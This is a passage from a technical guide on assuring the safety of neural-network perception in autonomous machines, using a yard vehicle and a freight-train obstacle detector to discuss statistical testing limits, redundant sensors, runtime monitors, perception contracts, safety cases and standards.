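The 3/p rule requires independent samples, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. If each person stays in view for ten seconds, or 100 frames, then 3 × 10^7 frames contain only 300,000 encounters, which support a limit of one miss in 100,000 encounters rather than one in ten million frames. Encounters can also depend on each other. If the vehicle meets the same worker in the same jacket 50 times in a shift, and the network either detects that worker every time or never does, the 50 encounters count as one.

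The sample must also match the operational profile. Suppose workers start repairing trailers at night, so that people crouching under floodlights make up 0.3 per cent of encounters instead of 0.1, and upright people make up 9.7 per cent. With the miss rates in the first table, the overall rate rises to 1.7 × 10^-7, and the unchanged network no longer meets its target. If testers avoid bad weather or work only day shifts, the sample is mismatched from the start.

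Labels have to be reliable enough to reveal the failures. If the people checking the recordings notice only half of the network's misses, the testers need 6/p encounters instead of 3/p. If a second network does the checking and overlooks the same people as the first, no number of encounters is enough. One person would need 52 years to check 3 × 10^7 encounters, at ten seconds per encounter and 1,600 working hours a year.

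Finally, the result applies only to the network that was tested. Retraining it to correct a miss produces a different network, so the count of clean encounters starts again from zero. Developers may also change a network when they install it. In its draft standard 24029-3, ISO/IEC tells them to use statistical methods to check whether a change of hardware, numerical precision or supporting software violates the limits they verified earlier. For a limit of 10^-7, a new random test of the installed network would be as long as the first. Comparing both versions on the same recordings is more practical, because only encounters where their outputs differ need further attention.

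### Adding prior evidence

Developers usually know something about a network before the final test, and Bayesian methods let them combine this knowledge with the test results. Developers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the failure rate p. For each possible p, they multiply the prior by the probability of the observed results. They then rescale the products to get the posterior, which describes their updated beliefs.

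If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian calculation gives almost the same answer as before, namely 95 per cent probability that p is below 10^-7 after 3 × 10^7 clean encounters. It also gives a sobering prediction. After n clean encounters, the probability that the next m will be clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this is about one half, as Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in 1993. Without other evidence, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another thousand. Littlewood had already concluded, in a passage that Butler and Finelli quote, that even if a system had reached ultra-high reliability, nobody could establish this "in an acceptable time".

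Stronger prior evidence shortens the test. Suppose an assessor of the yard vehicle's braking code has studied proofs and reviews and believes with 90 per cent probability that the code contains no fault at all. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent lies just above the limit of 10^-7. The assessor reaches 95 per cent confidence when

0.1 × e^(−np) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−np)) = 0.05

This gives np = 0.75, so 7.5 million clean encounters are enough, a quarter of the earlier number.

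An assessor cannot make this argument for the neural network. Bensalem and colleagues explain that engineers may think conventional software could be perfect, but that failures of trained models are too easy to find for anyone to expect a perfect one in a real application. The prior must therefore describe how small p is, which requires a different kind of evidence.

Tests of an earlier version might supply some of the required evidence. If that version passed 2 × 10^7 encounters and the assessor counts each as half an encounter for the new version, the number of new encounters required falls from 3 × 10^7 to 2 × 10^7. The choice of discount is critical because retraining can introduce new misses. An assessor should therefore calculate the result for several priors. If the conclusion holds only for the most optimistic prior, it depends on that prior rather than on the tests.

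### Obstacle detection on freight trains

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) tried to reach a very low failure rate by measuring several mediocre detectors separately and multiplying their error rates. They studied driverless freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h on open track, where people and vehicles can get onto the line. The hazard is that the detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Based on other analysts' work, they allowed 10^-7 such failures an hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. Railway standards do not yet set a limit for trains without staff.

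The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. It therefore fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it, leaving aside faults in the components that compare their results.

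Peleska and colleagues assumed that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, because published results suggested that rates below 2 per cent were out of reach. They also assumed that an obstacle or degraded image data occurs twice a day. If the channels fail independently, the calculation is short:

- One module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles. With two demands in 24 hours, it fails 1.3 × 10^-4 times an hour, more than a thousand times the limit.
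- Three modules together miss 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10^-9 of obstacles and fail 3.4 × 10^-10 times an hour, almost 300 times below the limit.

Measuring a 4 per cent error rate takes a manageable number of images. Peleska and colleagues wanted the true rate to exceed the measured one by no more than 0.001, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The normal approximation requires

3.09 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / n) ≤ 0.001

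With a small correction for counting whole images, this gives 367,702 images.

They nevertheless considered plain random testing inadequate. A network does not sort images as people do, so choosing different types of obstacle does not ensure that the samples are independent or that they exercise all the relevant neurons. This objection is sound when testers pick images by type, but much weaker when they draw images at random from operation, because independence then depends on how they draw the images and not on how the network processes them.

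Their alternative is to examine the network's internal calculations. They first group images into clusters by the correct answer and the network's output, so that missed obstacles, for example, are separate from correctly detected ones. They then divide each cluster into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines through pixel space connects them and the network's output is the same everywhere along it.

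This is a stricter basis for an equivalence class than a tester's intuition because it relies on what the network computes. But a constant output can still be wrong for part of a class, so the method needs human labels to separate misses from correct answers.

The statistical test estimates how often a random image falls into each class. It adds up the probabilities of all classes in which the network misses obstacles, then adds the probability of meeting a class that nobody has found yet, as if every image in it were a miss. To estimate this last part, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every kind of coupon at least once. For classes with probabilities p₁ to p_k, the average number is

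∫ (1 − Π (1 − e^(−p_i·x))) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

With 100 equally common classes, this is about 519 draws. The testers then imagine one more class with probability p_u and calculate how many draws would almost certainly reveal it. If no new class appears in that many draws, they conclude that their list is complete.

For a single hidden class, this is essentially the zero-failure bound. Ruling out a class that contains one image in a thousand, with 99.9 per cent confidence, takes about 6,900 images. Rarer classes can remain hidden, and many of them together may matter. Peleska and colleagues tried their method of finding classes on a network that reads handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacles existed. The hazard rate of 3.4 × 10^-10 was therefore calculated from assumed inputs that railway experts considered plausible, not measured on a train.

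Its weakest point is the assumption that the two channels are independent. To check this, the researchers propose identifying the pixels that led each channel to its answer and applying a chi-squared test, a standard test for whether two variables are related. If the pixel patterns are related, the developers should retrain the network or change its structure. But two channels that work properly ought to rely on the same pixels, those of the obstacle, so the test could reject a good pair. Channels that rely on different pixels could still both miss a low-contrast obstacle, and finding no relation does not prove that there is none.

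A few shared failures would invalidate the result. Suppose one obstacle in a thousand is so close in colour to the track bed that all six channels miss it. Each channel could still have an error rate of 4 per cent, but the system would fail 8 × 10^-5 times an hour, about 800 times the limit. The system stays within the limit only if all six channels miss the same obstacle fewer than 1.2 times in a million. Showing this directly would take tests on 2.5 million obstacles without a failure. Assuming independence avoids those tests, but Butler and Finelli had warned that neither experiments nor argument could justify such an assumption at very low failure rates, even for separately written programs.

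The calculation also assumes that at least one camera detects when fog or snow has made its images useless, and that conventional parts of the system contain no design faults. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. They would therefore base certification on UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for failures caused by imperfect training. Under either standard, an assessor would still need evidence that the six channels rarely fail together.

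### Testing rare cases more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing difficult cases more often than they occur and giving each result a smaller weight. If testers draw inputs with probability q(x) instead of O(x), they estimate the error rate as

(1/n) × the sum of O(x)/q(x) over all failed tests

Suppose the yard vehicle's testers run a million encounters, half of them with people crouching under floodlights, although such encounters make up only 0.1 per cent of real ones. Each miss in this group then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. With the miss rate in the first table, the testers would see about 25 misses and estimate the group's contribution as 25 × 0.002 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10^-8, which is correct. A million encounters drawn from the ordinary profile would include only 1,000 with people crouching under floodlights, and the system would probably miss none of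 them.

The other 500,000 tests cover everyone else. If they all pass, the zero-failure bound on the miss rate for these people is still 6 × 10^-6, 60 times the target. Importance sampling can measure a weakness the testers already know about, but it doesn't show that the remaining encounters are safe. The result also depends on the weights. If people crouching under floodlights actually account for 0.3 per cent of encounters, the estimate of their contribution is a third of what it should be.

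Multi-level splitting tries to find rare failures without knowing where they are. A program draws random cases and keeps the 10 per cent that come closest to failing. It varies these to produce new cases, keeps the worst 10 per cent again, and repeats the process. If it reaches failure after seven steps, the estimated probability is 0.1^7, or 10^-7. Under ideal conditions, seven steps of 1,000 runs each give a standard error of about 25 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 160 million runs for the same precision.

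The method needs a score that worsens gradually as a case approaches failure, so, like a search program, it can miss a failure surrounded by cases with good scores. Its efficiency depends on this regularity, which random testing does not require.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lists splitting as a method of "statistical reliability engineering". Developers accept a network if the estimated probability of violating a robustness property is below a critical value set beforehand. ISO/IEC notes that such methods, unlike formal proofs, give no sound guarantee, but can explore an input space more widely and produce counterexamples.

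Assessors have to check what the probability refers to. In the draft's examples, it refers to local robustness, such as the chance that random noise changes the network's answer for one photograph. A result below 10^-7 for that photograph does not mean that the vehicle misses fewer than one encounter in ten million. The draft also lists measures of a network's uncertainty, such as how much its output varies when software randomly switches off some neurons. Low variation counts as a sign of robustness, but neither it nor stability under noise shows that the output is correct.

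### When the inputs change

Some statistical guarantees concern the size of an error instead of the frequency of misses. Conformal prediction, for example, can limit how far the yard vehicle overestimates distances. Testers might find that the largest overestimate in 999 random encounters is 0.8 m. If the next encounter comes from the same profile, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the largest overestimate, so the chance that the next one exceeds 0.8 m is at most one in a thousand. This holds for any network, but lowering the chance to one in ten million would again require about ten million encounters.

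This guarantee and the zero-failure bound no longer hold if the inputs in use stop matching the profile that the testers sampled. Engineers call this change distribution shift. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recognition system developed for equal numbers of men and women. If 80 per cent of its users are men, its overall performance may differ from the measured performance, even without any new kind of speaker.

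Developers can allow in advance for a limited shift in how often inputs occur. The error rate is a sum of O(x) over the failing inputs, so if no input becomes more than three times as likely, the error rate can at most triple. To keep the yard vehicle's network below 10^-7 after this shift, testing would have to show a rate of 3.3 × 10^-8 before it, which takes 9 × 10^7 encounters without an error. No factor of this kind limits the increase from an input that never occurred before, such as a worker in a new reflective suit.

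The draft requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and check the network against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. The yard's operator could not repeat a test of 3 × 10^7 encounters every month, but it could check whether the profile has changed. The vehicle has about 10,000 encounters in 1,000 hours. If people crouching under floodlights make up 0.1 per cent of them, about ten should appear, and a count of thirty would be a clear warning. The operator could then restrict night work until the testers have recalculated the error rate. This check covers only recorded attributes, so a change in the colour of the workers' jackets would go unnoticed if only light and posture were recorded.

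## Limiting the harm of errors that tests miss

The yard vehicle's developers would need 3 million hours of testing without a miss to show that the network misses fewer than one encounter in ten million. They can demand less of the network if other parts of the vehicle stop most of its misses from hurting anyone. If those parts catch a share s of the misses, the network may miss a proportion c of all encounters as long as

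c × (1 − s) ≤ 10^-7

If a safeguard catches 90 per cent of a perception system's misses, the system can miss ten times as often as it could without the safeguard, and the number of uncaught misses stays the same. If the safeguard catches 99.9 per cent, the system can miss a thousand times as often. The developers then also need evidence of what share of misses the safeguard catches.

### A supervisor with fixed limits

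A supervisor is conventional software that blocks commands outside a safe range. The Bureau of Indian Standards report calls this design a safety cage. A simple version for the yard uses only the vehicle's speed and its position on a map, and limits the vehicle to 5 km/h beside parked trailers.

This limit makes the network's task much easier. At 5 km/h the vehicle needs just under 1 m to stop, compared with 8.7 m at 15 km/h. If someone steps out 8 m ahead and the vehicle has to stop at least 2 m away, it can travel for another 3.6 seconds, or 5 m, before braking. The network can miss the person in 36 successive frames and still report them in time in the 37th. The earlier requirement, for someone 12 m ahead of a vehicle at 15 km/h, allowed only three misses.

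The speed limit works whatever the network gets wrong, because the supervisor doesn't use the network's output. The limit does depend on the vehicle's position, which should not be worked out from the same camera. It slows the vehicle on every trip, whether or not anyone is there, so passing a 60 m row of trailers takes 43 seconds instead of 14.

A supervisor that reacts to people has to allow for the time the vehicle takes to slow down. The Bureau of Indian Standards report recommends barrier functions for this purpose. With a distance of d metres to a person standing still, a speed of v metres per second and braking at 1 m/s², the vehicle can still stop 2 m away as long as

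d − 2 − v²/2 ≥ 0

At 15 km/h the supervisor must therefore brake when d falls to 10.7 m. Engineers can prove that such a short rule is correct, but the value of d has to come from a sensor. If the camera network supplies d and misses a person, the supervisor receives no value for d and does not brake.

### A second sensing channel

The developers could add a lidar and stop the vehicle if either the camera or the lidar detects a person. The lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, so darkness and dull clothing affect it less than they affect a camera. The table shows how often the camera network can be allowed to miss people once the lidar is added, and how long the developers must test the network without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that it stays within that limit.

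| Share of the camera's misses that the lidar also misses | Camera may miss | Test hours |
|---|---|---|
| All (no useful lidar) | 1 in 10^7 | 3,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10^6 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^4 | 3,000 |

If the lidar misses one encounter in 1,000 and its misses are independent of the camera's, the last row applies. One vehicle could complete that test in less than a year. But if the lidar misses one in ten of the encounters that the camera misses, the test takes a hundred times as long, even if the lidar still misses only one in 1,000 overall.

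The developers cannot distinguish these cases by testing the lidar alone. To show that the lidar misses no more than one in 1,000 of the encounters the camera misses, they need about 3,000 encounters that the camera missed and the lidar caught. If the camera misses one encounter in 10,000, collecting these would take 30 million encounters, or the 3 million hours they wanted to avoid. The short test is enough only if knowledge of how the sensors fail supports the claim that their failures are independent, or nearly so.

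Combining the channels also adds their false alarms together. If the camera causes one needless stop every ten hours and the lidar one every five, the vehicle makes about three in ten hours. Stopping only when both channels agree would remove most of these, but then a miss by either channel could cause an accident. The lidar alone misses 10,000 times as many encounters as the target allows.

### Why separate channels fail together

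Two channels can fail together without any direct connection between them, simply because some situations are hard for both. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1 per cent of encounters but for half of each channel's misses. In rain, the camera then misses 0.5 per cent of people and the lidar 5 per cent. Even if the two are independent in rain and independent in dry weather, they both miss the same person in

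0.01 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 2.5 × 10^-6

of all encounters, plus a negligible number in dry weather. This is 25 times the target, although the overall miss rates are still one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the same pattern in ordinary software in 1986. They ran a million random tests on 27 programs that different people had written separately from one specification. More than one program failed in 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that programs built by deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. This favours adding a lidar rather than a second camera for work at night, but not in fog, which scatters laser light too.

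Different neural networks also share weaknesses, since the altered images that Szegedy and colleagues produced often misled several of them. Those images were found by deliberately searching for errors, so the finding does not measure how often two networks would miss the same worker in a yard. The Bureau of Indian Standards report recommends separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to make shared failures less likely. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures. Simulation is weak evidence of this if it makes perception too easy, as it did for the laser-based system that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested.

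Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, have no serious doubt that diverse components generally make a system more reliable. But they explain that it is hard to show that diversity helps in a particular case and to estimate by how much. An assessor can therefore welcome the lidar and still reject the 3,000-hour test. The freight-train design that multiplied the error rates of six channels has the same weakness.

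### Checking consistency over time

Because people do not vanish from one frame to the next, a monitor can check a network's output without examining the image. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built such a monitor for a pedestrian detector in the CARLA driving simulator. Its one rule was that while an object classified as a pedestrian remains within 30 m ahead, the detector must report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames.

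The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult scenarios, the detector broke the rule without any sign of trouble, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those (93.5 per cent). In one case, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

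Both numbers come from small samples. With 29 successes in 31 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79 to 99 per cent. Yang and Wang give an upper limit of 3.6 per cent for the false-alarm rate. At that rate per encounter, the yard vehicle would stop needlessly about three times in an eight-hour shift. Yang and Wang also defined a failure as a breach of the same rule that the monitor checks, so the detection rate is likely to be lower for failures in general.

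In the two scenarios that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A monitor could not check this rule as written on a vehicle in use, because it cannot determine which objects are really pedestrians. It could check that a tracked object's label does not change from "pedestrian" to "statue", but this would help only if the detector had recognised the pedestrian at some point.

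A consistency check catches flicker and sudden losses in the network's detections. But it misses the network's most dangerous error, which is failing to report a worker in any frame.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor looks for inputs unlike those the developers trained and tested with. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that researchers have used overlapping names for three different tasks:

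- checking that the system is within its operational design domain, for example with a weather sensor and a map
- recognising inputs that differ from the training data
- recognising inputs on which this particular network will make a mistake

To compare new inputs with the training data, a program can record the values that a late layer of the network computes for each training image. When the network is in use, the program measures how far the current values are from the nearest recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit. The range check that Cheng and colleagues needed for their motorway proof is a simple version of this monitor. Such a monitor might detect a mud-covered lens or a new kind of reflective suit.

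Dario and colleagues, however, call unfamiliarity "at best, a rough proxy" for error, because a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. If it has learned to ignore the outline of a crouching worker in grey, the values in its late layers may look just like those for an empty yard. The network's own confidence score is not a reliable alternative, since the Bureau of Indian Standards report warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Most of these methods were also made for networks that classify whole images, and few exist for object detectors.

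When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate causes many needless stops for each error caught. Suppose the network misses one encounter in 10,000, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80 per cent of the missed encounters and 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 encounters, or 10,000 hours, the monitor would catch eight of the ten misses and cause about 1,000 needless stops. The two remaining misses would still be 200 times the target. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more misses but stop the vehicle more often.

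### Falling back to a safe state

An alarm is useful only if the machine can do something safe in response. Yang and Wang list three kinds of reaction: stopping, switching to a backup system, and continuing with reduced performance, for example more slowly and farther from others. The Bureau of Indian Standards report adds that the machine must still be able to reach the safe state. At 15 km/h the yard vehicle takes more than four seconds to stop, so an alarm when a person is 5 m ahead comes too late.

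Stopping can also create hazards, such as a collision from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this problem for automatic emergency braking, which they consider a good example of a simple safeguard. It needs only a basic sensor such as radar and a few rules about vehicle dynamics, so engineers can thoroughly examine how it works in narrow conditions, such as forward collisions below 80 mph. But it may brake hard when gentle braking a little earlier would have been enough, or when the main system was already planning to steer around the obstacle.

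To reduce such interventions, they propose an intermediate safety system with its own, simpler trained model of the surroundings. In their example, a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard once the car got close, but the intermediate system has already detected an unidentified and possibly dangerous obstacle, so the car changes lanes. Developers don't have to prove that the intermediate system is safe, because it only has to reduce how often the emergency system is needed. However, they have to design all the layers together, or disagreements between the layers will keep stopping the car.

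Frequent needless stops can also tempt operators to switch a safeguard off. The yard vehicle could slow to 5 km/h for a weak alarm and stop only for a strong one. Slowing delays the vehicle by a few seconds each time and still leaves room to brake for someone the camera detects late.

### How much error the controller can tolerate

Not every perception error is dangerous. A perception contract sets out which errors a controller can tolerate, so that engineers can verify the network and the controller separately. For each true state x, such as the actual distance to a person, the contract M(x) lists the outputs that perception may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

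- *Conformance:* in every environment the contract covers, the actual output lies in M(x).
- *Correctness:* the controller keeps the machine safe whichever output in M(x) it receives.

The yard vehicle's distance tolerances already form such a contract. For a person at d metres, the network must report a distance between d − 3 and d + 1. Engineers can prove correctness from the braking code and the vehicle's physics without using any images, because only conformance depends on the network.

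In use, the vehicle has only the reported distance, so it must use the contract to infer the range of possible true distances. A report of 21 m means the person is between 20 and 24 m away. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, turned this idea into a correction program. It works out which states could have produced the current output and passes the most dangerous one to the controller as if it were true. The yard vehicle would therefore brake as if the person were 20 m away.

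Miao and colleagues tested the program on a simulated car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 when it received true positions from the simulator. When two neural networks estimated the positions instead, it hit the other vehicle or left its lane in all 45 scenarios without clear weather. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73 per cent), and the nine clear-weather scenarios remained safe. The corrected runs took on average 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception, so the car was not simply braking all the time. The researchers deliberately chose extreme weather, so the 45 failures are weak evidence of how the car would perform in ordinary driving.

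The results varied greatly with the controller, although the networks and the correction method stayed the same:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance. They had trained a second network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs to estimate the set of possible states, rather than deriving the set from a proof. Their safety theorem requires the set to always contain the true state, but on test data the estimated set did so only 91.2 per cent of the time. The correction therefore still relies on an inference from tested to untested inputs, now about the second network.

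A contract also helps little when the network doesn't report a person at all. If an empty report could mean that someone is standing 3 m ahead, the program would have to assume so, and the vehicle would never move. The yard vehicle's contract must therefore rule out missed people within 20 m, and the developers have to verify this by other means. But they no longer need to worry about distance errors that braking can compensate for.

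### Relying on the surrounding system

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". They want developers to put their effort into the parts of the system that surround the learned component. They think confidence in a critical system comes from knowing how it works and how it fails. Nobody knows this for a large trained network, so they want engineers to treat it as an untrusted component and check it from outside with a guard.

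*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives two reasons why a guard can be easier to verify than the component it checks. Checking a result is often simpler than producing it, and a few external measurements may be enough to show that a system is in a safe region. For example, engineers can protect a nuclear reactor by monitoring temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the core. Bloomfield and Rushby also know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This record supports trust in conventionally built guards, but only where engineers have specified the right checks.

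To check whether the path ahead is free of people, a perception system's guard must locate any people there, which is the network's own task. A reactor's guard does not have this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that although a conventional guard can check a car's driving decisions against a model of its surroundings, the perception system builds that model. According to Dario and colleagues, computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks that could provide an independent check.

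*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) explains that safety rules usually refer to quantities such as positions and speeds, which perception-based systems often lack or can obtain only through further perception modules. The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses a learned summary of recent images instead of the physical state. It aims for a lower bound on the safety margin that is valid with a chosen probability, but the learned summary also has to be verified.

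Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a checker for perception may itself need AI, and ask for checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". If the checker is a trained network, demonstrating its reliability is again limited by the zero-failure bound. For the longer term, they suggest perception that uses a model of the world to predict what the sensors will record next, and treats a large difference between the prediction and the recording as a warning. This is a research proposal, and they haven't measured how well it would work in a vehicle.

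How serious the difficulty is depends on what the guard has to recognise. A lidar guard can stop the yard vehicle for anything solid in its path without distinguishing a worker from a pallet. Its geometry is simple enough to analyse, and developers can test it with objects of known size and reflectivity, but it also stops for empty boxes. It needs an exception when the vehicle backs up to a trailer, because the trailer is solid too, yet someone could be standing between them. During this manoeuvre, the supervisor could limit the speed to 1 km/h, at which the vehicle stops within 4 cm, and a contact switch on the bumper could trigger the brakes.

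Some hazards cannot be simplified in this way. A car must stop at a red traffic light, but lidar does not measure the light's colour. Unless the light also transmits its state by radio, any guard that checks the network's answer must also interpret an image.

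## Building the safety case and getting it assessed

The yard vehicle's developers now have a hazard analysis, stability proofs, test results and an analysis of the lidar. A safety case connects these in a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones until a test report, proof or calculation can support each one.

Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that some engineers draw it only to document decisions they have already made, and that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. AMLAS helps developers decide what evidence to produce for a trained model, and Assurance 2.0 helps them examine the argument built on that evidence.

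### AMLAS

The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. AMLAS divides the work into six stages, and developers write part of the safety case in each.

| Stage | What the developers must argue | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirement the trained component has to meet | Report people within 20 m in time to stop |
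| 2. Requirements | Meeting the component's own requirements is enough to meet that one | The limits for brightness, distance errors and missed frames |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Crouching workers appear in varied clothing and light |
| 4. Learning | The model and training method suit the task | Results for this network and the rejected ones |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept from its developers | Proofs and random tests |
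| 6. Deployment | It still meets them inside the machine, which can cope with its errors | Tests with the real camera, computer and lidar |

Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS because the evidence takes a lot of work to produce, the process is largely manual, and it does not fully cover systems that keep learning in use. The last point doesn't affect the yard vehicle, whose network is frozen. AMLAS also sets no pass marks, which is a more serious limitation for an assessor. Two teams could complete all six stages and produce diagrams that look the same, even if one used 1,000 test encounters and the other used a million.

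### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue for guarding AI components from outside, also developed Assurance 2.0, which allows only five kinds of step in an argument. Chen and colleagues list all five. The examples are from the yard.

- *Concretion* makes a vague claim specific. "The vehicle is safe for people on foot" becomes "it misses fewer than one encounter in ten million".
- *Substitution* replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, for example when developers test a copy of the network on an office computer instead of the one in the vehicle.
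- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as daylight and floodlighting.
- *Calculation* derives a claim from numbers, for example by multiplying the miss rates of the camera and the lidar.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a document, such as a test log.

A step in the argument may need a side claim to justify it, with its own evidence. Multiplying the camera and lidar failure probabilities, for example, requires the side claim that the two sensors fail independently. An ordinary report could leave this assumption unstated.

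Developers also have to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. For example, "heavy rain affects both sensors" is a defeater for the claim that the sensors are independent. The developers must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They are finished when no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. They can't meet that standard by claiming that the network never misses anyone, because one photograph could refute it. A claim about how often the network misses people is harder to refute, since it may still be true after a single miss.

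Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence favours a claim over its opposite. One simple measure divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a good network misses one encounter in 100,000 and a poor one misses one in 10,000. The good network would pass 1,000 encounters without a miss with probability 0.99, and the poor one with probability 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, so passing this test is almost no evidence that the network is the good one. For 30,000 encounters without a miss, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.05, and the ratio is about 15.

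Chen and colleagues add a checklist for finding missing claims. They divide development into requirements, verification and use after release, and examine the steps in each under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "people" in the verification stage, for example, the yard's developers might ask whether the annotators had seen the network's answers before labelling the images. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting set of arguments as complete, but developers who use the checklist could still miss some claims.

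### A compact case for the yard vehicle

The following case uses invented results and covers the camera and lidar together.

*Claim.* In this yard, in daylight or floodlighting and without snow or dense fog, network version 4 and the lidar together miss fewer than one in ten million of the people who come within 20 m of the vehicle.

*Assumptions.* The vehicle travels at up to 15 km/h and brakes at 1 m/s² or more. It meets ten people an hour, and people crouching under floodlights make up 0.1 per cent of encounters. A supervisor limits the vehicle to 5 km/h beside parked trailers.

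| Smaller claim | Evidence | Counter-evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the hazard | Hazard analysis and stopping distances | At 15 km/h the vehicle cannot stop for someone who steps out 8 m ahead | A trailer parked outside its marked bay is not on the supervisor's map |
| Changes in brightness do not hide people | Proofs for 990 of 1,000 images | Six of the ten failures show grey clothing at dusk | The proofs cover only these photographs |
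| The camera misses at most one person in 10,000 | 30,000 random encounters without a miss | A search found misses of workers crouching in black under floodlights | Only about 30 of the encounters were with people crouching under floodlights |
| The lidar catches all but one in 1,000 of the people the camera misses | The sensors work on different physical principles | Heavy rain affects both | Nobody has measured this |

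The 30 encounters in the third row are only enough to rule out miss rates above about one in ten for people who crouch under floodlights. The search already found such misses, so the developers need to test this group separately.

The evidence for the fourth row is even weaker, because the camera missed nobody in the random test and so left no cases for checking whether the lidar detects people the camera misses. If both smaller claims held, together they would just meet the target. The direct evidence is that the two sensors together missed nobody in 30,000 encounters. This supports an upper limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, which is a thousand times the target. At ten encounters an hour, that limit would allow one dangerous failure every 1,000 hours.

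An assessor should therefore reject the claim, even though every test in the third row passed. The developers can remove the case's dependence on the fourth row by changing the design. They could limit the vehicle to 5 km/h wherever people may walk, so that it can stop in under a metre, and fit a laser scanner that already has a SIL 2 certificate for detecting people outdoors. The scanner then performs the safety function, and the camera network only slows the vehicle early to make abrupt stops rarer. The vehicle becomes slower, but the developers no longer have to show that a network misses fewer than one encounter in ten million.

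### What the standards and rules require

The table compares the main routes to approval. Some of these documents are drafts, so the table dates their status where it may change.

| Route | Status and force | Main requirement | Treatment of untested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (cars) | International standard, 2022; voluntary | Find and reduce hazards of functions that work as built but prove inadequate | Developers must argue that unknown hazardous situations are rare enough |
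| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Publicly available specification, 2024; voluntary | A safety life cycle for AI components and an assurance argument | Checks of data coverage, plus monitoring in use |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (industry) | Technical report, 2024; guidance only | None; describes risks and methods | Criteria for test data, with no failure rate |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (industry) | Part 3 in committee draft, April 2026; voluntary once published | Will turn the subject of TR 5469 into requirements | Not settled until publication |
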